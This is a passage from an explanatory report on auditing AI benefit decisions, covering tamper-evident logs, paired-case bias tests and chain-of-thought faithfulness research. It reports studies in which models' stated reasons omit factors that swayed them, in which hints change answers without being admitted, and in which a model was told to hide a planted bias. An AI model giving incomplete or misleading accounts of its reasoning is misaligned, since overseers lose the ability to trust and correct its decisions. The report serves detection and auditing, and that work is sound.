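A form can also limit how people reason. An examiner who enters in eCAT that a claimant is working gets a series of questions about work, while one who enters the opposite follows a different sequence. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that such a tool can keep lawful lines of reasoning out of the official explanation. A court then cannot tell whether the examiner rejected an argument or the software never offered it.

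Talbert's main evidence is a software change that stopped examiners from using rule 204.00, part of the US Social Security Administration's tables for disability decisions, to settle a claim by itself. This example is weaker than it sounds because the change may simply have enforced the agency's own policy. Its manual tells examiners that the rule can never settle a claim and may serve only as a framework for the decision (Social Security Administration, 2024). In Talbert's other, clearer example, US immigration authorities removed the "release" recommendation from a tool that assesses detainees, and one study estimated that releases fell by half.

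There is also good evidence for eCAT. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) examined 500 claims that examiners had decided without a medical consultant's sign-off, checking for four policy issues that examiners were supposed to address. The 134 files completed without eCAT had 11 omissions, and the 366 completed with it had none. Of 52 hearing judges and attorneys who replied to a survey, 36 found the tool's explanations sufficient, although only 28 called them a clear improvement.

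Examiners approved 39.1 percent of the claims they processed with eCAT and 50.0 percent of those they processed without it. The tool may have stopped them from approving claims that the rules did not support, or it may have made some valid claims harder to approve. The investigators did not check whether the decisions were correct or compare the examiners' experience, so it is unclear from their figures which explanation is right. The Social Security Administration now seems to be moving away from the tool, since a revision of its *SSA-416 Medical Evaluation* removed the references to "eCAT or legacy systems".

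As a simple precaution, the fund should log the version of the form along with the answers, so that a reviewer can see which options the caseworker had. The form should also have a space for reasons that no code covers.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns an entry of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the entry should produce a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the previous one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but ordinary arithmetic can show the principle.

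Let c be an entry's application number plus the dollars paid. Each fingerprint h is the remainder after dividing by 997:

hₙ = (13 × hₙ₋₁ + cₙ) mod 997, starting from h₀ = 0

| Entry | c | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Application 101, $600 paid | 701 | 701 | 701 |
| 2. Application 102, refused | 102 | 242 | 842 |
| 3. Application 103, $600 paid | 703 | 858 | 682 |

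For entry 2, 13 × 701 + 102 is 9,215, which leaves a remainder of 242. Suppose an employee takes $600 and alters this entry to show a payment to application 102. Its content number becomes 702 and its correct fingerprint becomes 842, which doesn't match the 242 in the log. If the employee also replaces the 242, entry 3 fails the check because its fingerprint was calculated from the old value. The employee then has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain ends in 682 instead of 858.

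Someone who controls the whole log can do that in seconds. The chain is useful only if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint, so the fund could send the latest one to its auditor every evening. An auditor who had received 858 would notice the rewritten log. The auditor would also notice if someone deleted entry 3, even though the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

A competent forger could defeat the toy function by adding 997 to a content number, which leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Real hash functions are designed to make such substitutions practically impossible.

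### Retention, privacy and access

A log that supports reruns contains bank statements and medical bills, many of them from people who received nothing from the fund. The law requires the fund to keep some records for a minimum period. The fund should have a purpose for keeping those records longer, or for keeping anything else.

The original files matter most while an applicant can still appeal. After that, the fund could delete most of them and keep the codes, extracted facts and outcomes. These are enough to calculate many statistics but not to rerun old cases, so the fund might keep a small sample of complete files for longer under tighter control.

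Deletion can conflict with tamper evidence, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The fund should combine the data with a long random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone who had the fingerprint of an applicant's income could try every amount below $2,500 until one matched. Once the fund deletes both the data and the random number, nobody can recover the income, and the chain still passes its checks.

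Written reasoning and summaries need the same protection as the documents because they may contain guesses about things the applicant never disclosed, for example that a gap in their work history was due to illness.

Caseworkers need the files they handle, while an auditor looking for patterns needs thousands of cases but usually no names. DLA Piper recommends masking sensitive data where it is unnecessary, but an auditor may need data that a caseworker does not. For example, nobody can find out that the model treats shelters differently if the log has no addresses. The fund could hide the address from caseworkers once someone has confirmed that the applicant lives in the district, and keep the type of housing for the auditor.

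The fund shouldn't count on OpenAI to have a copy of the model's responses. If the fund tells OpenAI not to store them, which may be sensible for privacy, the fund's own log could be the only record of what the model wrote.

### Letting a published rule decide

So far, the fund's model has both made the decision and explained it. The fund could instead use the model only to extract facts from each file, and use ordinary code to apply the published rule to those facts.

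The log entry for the applicant in the shelter might look like this.

| Item | Value in the log | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | Yes | Model, quoting a letter from the shelter |
| Monthly household income | $1,350 | Model, quoting the form |
| Age of the bank statement | 12 days | Code, from a date the model copied |
| Statement shows a loss of income | No | Model |
| File shows an unavoidable bill | No | Model |
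| Outcome | Refuse, document requirement not met | Code |

Here, the recorded rule is necessarily the cause of the refusal. The code reads only the values in the table, and it refuses because they include neither a loss of income nor an unavoidable bill. Anyone can repeat that step without access to the model and get the same result. The fund can also tell the applicant which value would have to change.

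The address can still affect the outcome one step earlier, when the model reads the bank statement. Suppose the model reads the same statement less generously when the applicant lives in a shelter, so it answers "no" for the shelter and "yes" for the flat. The code correctly applies the rule to both answers. The log then records the true reason for the code's refusal, but not the address's effect on the model's answer.

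An unmentioned factor has the most room to influence how the model applies the words "sudden" and "unavoidable" in the fund's document requirement. Whether a car repair was unavoidable is a judgment, unlike whether a date is within 60 days, and a model may judge it differently for different people. If the model can also answer "unclear" and send a file to staff, an unmentioned factor may influence which applicants have to wait. The code may also not match the published rule, for example if it counts 60 days from the decision instead of the application.

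The fund can reduce the problem by asking narrow questions. One request to the model can check residence, and a separate request can show it only the bank statement, with the name and address blacked out. When the model answers "yes", the fund can require a quotation and have code confirm that the words are in the file. These refusals depend on a "no", which is harder to check because there is nothing to quote. The fund could have the model list what each attachment shows, and have a caseworker look at every file that fails only because of a "no".

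For this fund, the better design is to have the model extract the facts and have code apply the rule. The fund already has fixed conditions for payment, and a model that makes its own exceptions to them is a risk, even when the exceptions are kind. A caseworker can make exceptions openly and record the reason. Letting the model decide would take less work to build, though, and the model could deal with circumstances that the rule's writers didn't foresee. Separating the steps also doesn't guarantee better accuracy, as the mixed results of Hölter and colleagues' billing checker suggest.

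### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more general argument for such designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules.

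Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reader may not know which cases those are.

Rudin argues that black boxes are often not significantly more accurate than interpretable models on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or income, once the developers have prepared the data well, although accuracy is the usual defence of black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, for example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin expects similar results elsewhere because,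 when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Critics question how far the argument extends. Zachary Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a simple type of model can become as hard to follow as a complex one if it uses hundreds of heavily processed features. Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors rely on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and argues that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

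London's reply is stronger for medicine than for benefits decisions, because a doctor can find out later whether the patient recovered. The fund has no comparable outcome to check, since eligibility depends on its own rules, not a prediction. A person it refuses may also be entitled to reasons, however accurate the system is on average.

The fund's case is easier than Rudin's in one respect. Its developers do not have to search for a simple model that predicts as well as a complicated one, because the published conditions already define the correct answer. But they can't easily replace the model that reads the documents. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data that is already in tables, unlike the contents of a photographed pay slip. The fund could therefore end up applying an interpretable rule to facts extracted by a black box.

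The design is also less useful for a scheme without fixed conditions. If the fund had money for only 2,000 payments and wanted to help the people in greatest need, it would first have to define need. It could publish a points system, but this would omit some applicants' circumstances. If it let a model rank applicants instead, the reasons in the log would again be the model's own account of its choice.

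## Testing stated reasons by changing one detail of the case

In the shelter example, changing the address to a private flat reversed the decision in every rerun. That is strong evidence about one applicant, but the fund also needs to know whether the model treats people in shelters or hostels worse in general. A paired-case test makes the same change in many files and compares the decisions. The operator doesn't need to see inside the model, so the test also works on a model rented from a provider.

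### A worked test of hostel addresses

Suppose a caseworker suspects that the model is harder on people who live in hostels. The fund takes 2,000 past applications from its log and makes two copies of each, identical except that one gives a private flat as the address and the other a hostel. Both addresses are in the district, so that the residence rule doesn't affect the result. The fund then runs all 4,000 copies with the model version, prompt and settings it uses for real cases. Each copy goes in a separate request, so the model never processes the two together.

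The invented results are as follows.

| | Hostel copy approved | Hostel copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| Flat copy approved | 1,240 | 90 |
| Flat copy refused | 50 | 620 |

The model made the same decision on both copies in 1,860 pairs. In the other 140, it approved only the flat copy 90 times and only the hostel copy 50 times. Overall, it approved 66.5 percent of the flat copies and 64.5 percent of the hostel copies.

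Some of these flips are probably chance, because the model can decide differently on two identical copies. But chance should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the imbalance is too large for that. If b pairs flip one way and c pairs flip the other way:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The square root is the typical size of the gap when every flip is a coin toss. For 140 flips it is about 11.8. The fund's gap of 40 is 3.4 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7 times in 10,000. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a slightly more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the gap, which would lower the fund's z from 3.4 to 3.3.

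Finally, the fund reads the stated reasons in the 140 flipped pairs. In 12 of them, the address appears as a reason in at least one of the two log entries.

### When a factor counts as unmentioned

*Biases in the Blind Spot* gives a formal definition. Let x⁺ be the version of a case with the factor and x⁻ the version without it, and let M be the model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A flipped pair is one where M(x⁺) and M(x⁻) differ. The factor is unmentioned if it meets two conditions:

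1. The flips in the two directions are unequal, with a p-value from McNemar's test below a chosen limit α.
2. The share of flipped pairs in which the reasoning for either version cites the factor is no higher than a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 30 percent.

Citing a factor means using it to justify the decision, so copying the address from the form doesn't count. A remark that the address is "not a factor" does count under this definition. This is generous to the log, because the remark would be false if the address had changed the decision.

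The hostel address easily meets the second condition, since it was cited in only 12 of the 140 flips, or 8.6 percent. But some of these flips may be due to chance, and there would be no cause to cite the address in those. If all 50 flips in the hostel applicant's favour are chance, about 50 of the 90 against are probably chance too, leaving only 40 caused by the address. If all 12 citations fell among those 40, the citation rate there would be 30 percent, right at the threshold. The fund can check this by rerunning each flipped pair several times and reading the reasons only where the difference persists.

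The threshold suits research better than casework. It identifies factors that a model's stated reasons mostly omit, but a factor cited in 40 percent of flipped pairs would count as mentioned even though the reasons omitted it in the other 60 percent. An operator should report the citation rate alongside the verdict.

### Correcting for twenty tests

The fund would probably also test other factors, such as spelling mistakes, the applicant's first language or the bank's name. If it tested 20 factors that had no influence, each at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

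The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. With 20 factors, each needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or a z above about 3.0. The hostel address still passes, but a factor with a z of 2.5 fails, though it would have passed if tested alone. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias in hiring, and the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast looked significant before the correction but not after it.

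The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs of candidates for each job posting. Pairs that share a posting may flip together, so the researchers repeated their analysis with the posting as the unit. The fund would have to do a similar analysis, with the file as the unit, if it made its 2,000 pairs from only 500 files.

### From percentage points to refusals and dollars

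Suppose 3,000 people in hostels apply in a year. A difference of 2 percentage points would mean about 60 extra refusals, or $36,000 in withheld payments of $600 each. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 3.2 points, which corresponds to roughly 25 to 95 extra refusals, or $15,000 to $57,000.

These figures hold only if hostel applicants' files are much like the 2,000 in the test. If their documents are more often borderline, the address may change the decision in more of their cases, and the figures would then be too low.

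The 60 is also a net figure. Scaled up to 3,000 applicants, the flips come to 135 against people in hostels and 75 in their favour. Some of those flips are due to chance, so the fund shouldn't announce that the address harmed 135 people. It also shouldn't assume that only 60 decisions are unreliable.

### Unmentioned factors in hiring, loans and admissions

A person usually has to think of the factors to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates that step and the rest of the test. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased decision-maker, without seeing any of the tested model's answers. Other models write the paired versions, discard factors whose edits change too much else, and check whether the stated reasons cite the factor. Testing proceeds in stages and stops early when the result is clear or when a factor has almost no chance of reaching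 statistical significance.

They ran this procedure on seven models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The models made yes-or-no decisions on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

The procedure found 52 unmentioned factors, counting each model and task separately. Many overlap, since changing a pronoun and changing a first name both count as gender. Effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but have no direct evidence.

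Only 35 of the 52 effects have a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero. This count makes the results look weaker than they are, because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate samples. That method ignores the pairing and makes the intervals wider than necessary.

In the loan task, one edit was a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 pairs. In one pair where the decision flipped, one response described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the other said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion, and only 12.4 percent of responses across all flipped pairs did.

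The effects of writing style are more worrying for a hardship fund because its applicants may write in a second language or in a hurry. Gemma 3 12B approved loans 3.5 percentage points more often when the application was in flawless English than when it contained grammatical errors, but the quality of the English appeared in its stated reasons in only 1 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the wording was formal than when it was casual. In one pair, the applicant wanted $73,937 for a holiday. The model's stated reasons described this purpose as a "significant red flag" when the wording was casual, but the model approved the loan when the wording was formal.

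The researchers also tested the procedure by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The procedure detected 34 of 40 such biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the procedure correctly classed all 40 biases as mentioned. A single run is less reliable for finding every bias. In five repeats of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the procedure found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

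The study cost about $5,000 in model fees, or $97 for each unmentioned factor. For the fund, testing 20 factors with 2,000 pairs each would take 80,000 model runs, the same number as eight months of ordinary applications.

### Factors that the models did mention

The models cited most of the factors that influenced them. For six of the seven models (all but Grok), *Biases in the Blind Spot* lists 728 combinations of model, task and factor with a significant effect. In 679 of them (93 percent), the model cited the factor often enough to pass the 30 percent threshold. This share may be somewhat too high, because the paper elsewhere describes the citation check as coming before the significance test. The researchers did not test the factor's influence in another 875 combinations, because the model cited it so routinely in ordinary cases.

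The cited factors also include much larger effects, as these examples from different models show.

| Task | Change in the application | Effect on approvals, in points | Responses citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Better English | 21.5 | 79% |
| Hiring | Lives near the job | 20.0 | 100% |
| Hiring | Shows willingness to learn | 18.0 | 100% |
| Hiring | International experience | 11.5 | 100% |
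| Hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Admissions | Female instead of male | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Loans | Formal wording | 4.4 | 2.4% |

None of the 52 unmentioned factors shifted approvals by more than 6 points. A reviewer reading these models' stated reasons would therefore have learned about the strongest influences, but not about some weaker ones that matter legally. Whether the models disclosed a factor also depended on the task. For example, they openly stated English as a consideration in hiring but mostly left it out of their reasons for loan decisions.

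Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds in its logs far more than the other models. In admissions, it mentioned race in 67.5 percent of ordinary cases, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1, and sometimes treated minority status as a point in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant. An operator might prefer a model whose logs leave out less, but discussing race in the log doesn't make using it lawful.

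The researchers compared QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base, to see whether such training produces a fuller account of a model's decisions. In the loan task, QwQ-32B's stated reasons included 96 of the 99 factors that had a significant effect on its decisions, and the ordinary model's included 104 of 107, so each left three unmentioned. Both models favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ-32B favoured women and only the ordinary model favoured formal writing.

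Reasoning training thus made no visible difference here, although reasoning models had seemed to have a large advantage in hint tests, which add a cue meant to sway the model. The comparison covers one task and one pair of models, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so it is limited evidence about the models an operator would buy today.

### Anonymised résumés and required rationales

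Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether asking 18 models for reasons made their decisions about résumés for jobs in Singapore fairer. They wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. With the originals, that made 4,100 résumés.

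The models judged the résumés in two tasks. In the direct comparison, the model chose between a variant and its original. In the scoring task, it gave each résumé a mark from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group got the top mark for a job. They ran each task twice, once asking for only the answer and once asking for two or three sentences of explanation first.

| Task | Gap between best- and worst-treated groups, no rationale | Gap with rationale |
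|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Scoring | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The average gap grew slightly in both tasks, but some models improved and others got worse, and no test for a consistent direction was significant. It is safest to conclude that a short rationale did not reliably help. The evidence that it does harm is weaker.

Longer reasoning may reduce these effects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, models that reasoned step by step showed effects of 3 to 5 points in hiring, compared with the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found on the same résumés. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning switched on for *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a small advantage for applicants with Black-sounding names almost disappeared. They describe the rerun as exploratory, and it covered only hiring.

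Hiding names and addresses from the model may not hide what they reveal. In the Singapore study, the résumés had no names, but the models still identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages listed. In both the direct comparison and the scoring task, Chinese and Caucasian groups tended to do best and Malay and Indian groups worst. Similarly, if the fund blacked out a hostel address but left a payment to the hostel on the bank statement, the model could still infer where the applicant lived.

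Some of the added details might be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club, which could suggest technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that did not require any particular language. All four models selected the version associated with Chinese applicants most often. An employer might still value a widely spoken language, so this result does not prove that ethnicity was the cause.

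### Edits that change more than one thing

Changing only one detail is surprisingly hard. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the quality check threw out 235 of 556 proposed factors because too many of the edits changed something else that mattered. To test the effect of a school's prestige, for example, the editing model replaced an applicant's bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. To shorten a résumé, it cut accomplishments, so a preference for the longer version could be a sensible preference for the better candidate.

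Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that a name can suggest social class as well as race, so a test that changes only the name measures a response to both.

In the fund's case, a bank statement might show rent paid to a private landlord. If the fund changed only the address on the form, the hostel copy would be inconsistent with the statement, and the model might refuse it as suspected fraud. The fund would then wrongly conclude that the model was biased against hostel addresses. It can avoid this by having a caseworker read a sample of the pairs, and by running a control in which one private flat replaces another. If the control produces a similar imbalance, the hostel address does not explain the original result.

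The choice of cases can also distort the results. Vohra and Ravikiran found this in their own study when they tested whether the wording of the instructions mattered. Under one wording, applications with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the sampling scheme had attached those names to weaker applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points. The fund's test avoids this problem because every file appears once with each address. The problem would return if the fund saved money by running half the files with a flat as the address and the other half with a hostel.

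Comparing several groups at once can also make random variation look like a disparity. Suppose the fund tests six kinds of housing and measures the gap between the most and least favoured. To see whether this gap exceeds ordinary randomness, the fund might compare it with the difference between two runs of an identical file. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random results is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft and read a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The fund should compare the gap across six kinds of housing with the gap across six runs of an identical file.

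### Tests that the model can recognise

Some researchers show the model both versions at once. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) did this with a task similar to the hardship fund's. Fourteen models read requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and divided $10,000 among the applicants. When the requests in a group were identical except for the names, most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time, and the average gap by race was $36. When the requests also told different stories, with the names rotated so that each racial group got each story equally often, the gap rose to $121.

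The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias, or they may simply have treated identical requests identically, which is correct. Vohra and Ravikiran found that five newer models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal ranks are not necessarily a sign of a concealed view about race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, but they never did so after seeing a single application. The fund is therefore right to send each copy separately.

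The newer models also showed less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested 36 possible differences by race and gender in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues tested 24,024 pairs for each model and found that GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Most of the later models favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026 showed no clear gap. The fund can't infer from these results how its own model treats hostels, so it has to run the test.

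### Small effects and untested factors

A paired-case test can miss effects large enough to matter. If about 7 percent of pairs flip, as in the hostel test, and the fund corrects for 20 factors, a true effect of 2 points would reach significance only about 64 percent of the time. An effect of 1 point would mean 30 extra refusals among 3,000 hostel applicants, but the fund would need roughly 10,500 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

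Anyone reporting "no significant effect" should therefore also give the smallest effect the test could have detected. The fund can also check the test by planting a known bias, for example changing a few approvals of hostel copies into refusals and seeing whether the analysis finds them. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of various sizes in their ranking data, they reliably recovered the larger ones but not those as small as the differences in dispute.

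The other gap is harder to measure, because nobody can test a factor they haven't thought of. Automated suggestions help. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used them to find the preference for Spanish speakers, which earlier manual work on the same résumés had not covered. But a language model that reads 30 applications will miss some factors too. It might never suggest that the fund's model refuses more people whose documents are photographs instead of PDFs. Caseworkers and applicants who complain may notice patterns like that, so the fund should add their suggestions to the list.

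### Influence that may be fair

A significant result shows that a factor influences decisions, but not whether that influence is wrong. If the fund found that applicants with a letter from their employer did better than those with only a bank statement, and that the log rarely cited the letter, the log would be incomplete. The decisions probably wouldn't be unfair, though, because the letter is better evidence of lost income.

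The cause of a person's need is a harder case. In Lukk's test, models gave $469 more on average to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose own choices had led to it. People who had, for example, lost a job through drinking got $691 less than those who had made a more ordinary mistake, but $795 more if they said they were in treatment. These differences are several times as large as the gap by race, and they match surveys of whom the public considers deserving.

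The hardship fund's rules require a sudden loss of income or an unavoidable bill, and contain no condition about blame for losing a job. A model that refused people who had lost their jobs through drinking, while approving others with the same evidence of lost income, would be adding its own condition. Some donors might agree with that condition. If the fund does too, it should add the condition to the published rules so that applicants know about it and the model can cite it in the log.

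## Testing stated reasons by planting hints and editing the reasoning

A paired-case test can show that a hostel address changes decisions, but not whether the reasons in the log have any effect of their own. To find out, researchers either plant a cue in the input and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue's influence, or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

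### Four criteria for faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four criteria: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. A payment decision can fail any of them.

A single reasoning step is causally relevant if replacing it with its opposite would change the model's answer. Suppose the hardship fund's model approves a payment and writes that the pay slip dates from the past 60 days. If a tester edits that line so that the pay slip is too old, and the model still approves the payment, the line probably played no part in the approval.

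Causal dependence requires the conclusion to result from the reasoning. For example, a caseworker might leave a note in the file reading "probably refuse". The model refuses because of the note, then writes accurate sentences about a missing document. It would have approved without the note, so the refusal didn't depend on those sentences.

Reasoning is complete if it discloses every factor that was critical to the decision. The model might refuse an application because a bill is hard to read and the applicant lives in a hostel, when neither fact alone would have been enough. If the log cites only the bill, it gives a reason that did contribute but omits the hostel, so it is incomplete. Completeness doesn't require a record of every computation, such as how the model recognised the digits on the bill.

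Soundness means that the steps follow proper standards, such as correct arithmetic and the fund's own rules. A model that refuses an applicant because "$2,400 is above the $2,500 limit" has reasoned unsoundly. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but then, somewhat inconsistently, call all four criteria jointly necessary. For a log, soundness is better judged separately, because if the bad arithmetic did cause the refusal, the log has recorded the cause, and a reviewer can find and correct the mistake.

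### How a hint test works

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a cue, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning described the cue's influence, and merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

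The result is a simple fraction:

admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint ÷ all switched answers

The fund could run the same test on copies of 1,000 files that its model approves. It would add the line "Previous reviewer: probably refuse" to each copy, although its rules give such notes no weight. Suppose the model now refuses 150 of the copies, and for 45 of those the reasoning includes a statement that the note influenced the decision. The admission rate is 45/150, or 30 percent.

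Some of those refusals would have happened anyway. If the fund reruns the same files without the note and gets 20 refusals, the note probably caused only about 130 of the 150, and the admission rate is closer to 35 percent. Chance mattered little in Chua and Evans' study, where models switched answers 1 to 5 percent of the time for reasons unrelated to the cue, compared with roughly 10 to 30 percent when a cue was present.

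The fund should also read the files that the model still approved. If the reasoning in those files, too, often includes a statement that the note changed the decision, such a statement isn't good evidence that the note had that effect.

### Hint-test results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

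Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models that had such training. When the models used the hint, their written reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones. The table gives their admission rates.

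| Hint | Best ordinary model | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| A long argument for the suggested answer | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

DeepSeek's ordinary model mentioned the professor's influence only 7 percent of the time, so reasoning training seems to have made a large difference. But when the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero for every model.

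Chua and Evans tried asking for fuller reasons by adding an instruction to include all relevant factors, but it did not significantly help the ordinary models. They suspect that training is the cause. Developers often reward whole responses that people like, and people may prefer a confident explanation to one that defers to a professor. When GPT-4o rated pairs of responses with the same answer, it chose the one that left out the hint in 63 to 71 percent of decided comparisons. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the systems that developers use.

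*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) has the newest results, covering 12 open-weight models and 498 exam questions. The rate at which models admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Longer reasoning did not reliably mean fuller disclosure. OLMo-3-7B-Think typically wrote about four times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, but admitted using the hint 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

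When the hint was an answer from a stolen answer key, models admitted using it 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for an expert's opinion and 35.5 percent for their own supposed earlier answer. A benefits file is much more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or a previous decision than a stolen answer key. Exam questions are very different from benefit claims, but the fund should probably start by planting those two kinds of hint.

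Young also used a rough keyword count to compare how often the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning and in the final text they gave the user. The hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt asked the models only to select an answer and a short reply has little room for the hint. Still, if the fund's provider withholds the reasoning and the fund logs only the final answer, the log may omit an influence that the model had written down.

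### Different scores for the same model

DeepSeek-R1's output acknowledged the hint 39 percent of the time in Chen and colleagues' test, 59 percent in Chua and Evans' test with a hint attributed to a professor, and 74.8 percent in Young's test. Young used more explicit hints, accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and may have tested an updated version of the model, so these figures don't show steady improvement.

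The score depends on the judging method, even for identical responses. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied several methods to the same 10,276 responses. When the hint was an expert's opinion, a method that began with keywords counted as admissions 883 responses that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude accepted two that the keyword method rejected. The keyword method accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude was instructed to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

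In the published figures, the models' ranking changes with the method used, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first under the keyword-based method, with 98.9 percent, and seventh under Claude's judgment, with 68.3 percent. The fund shouldn't choose a model from such a ranking. It can test the candidates itself with the same hints and the same judge, and have a caseworker read a sample of the judge's verdicts.

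A high score would still be limited evidence, because the model's stated reasons may include the planted note every time and never show that it treats hostel addresses differently.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests alter the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead made four kinds of changes to the reasoning a large Anthropic model produced on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

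The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably had little effect on the answer. The researchers also inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 percent. The inserted mistake changed 24 to 20. The model then calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. In this case, the model was clearly using the written reasoning.

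The table shows roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers made the change.

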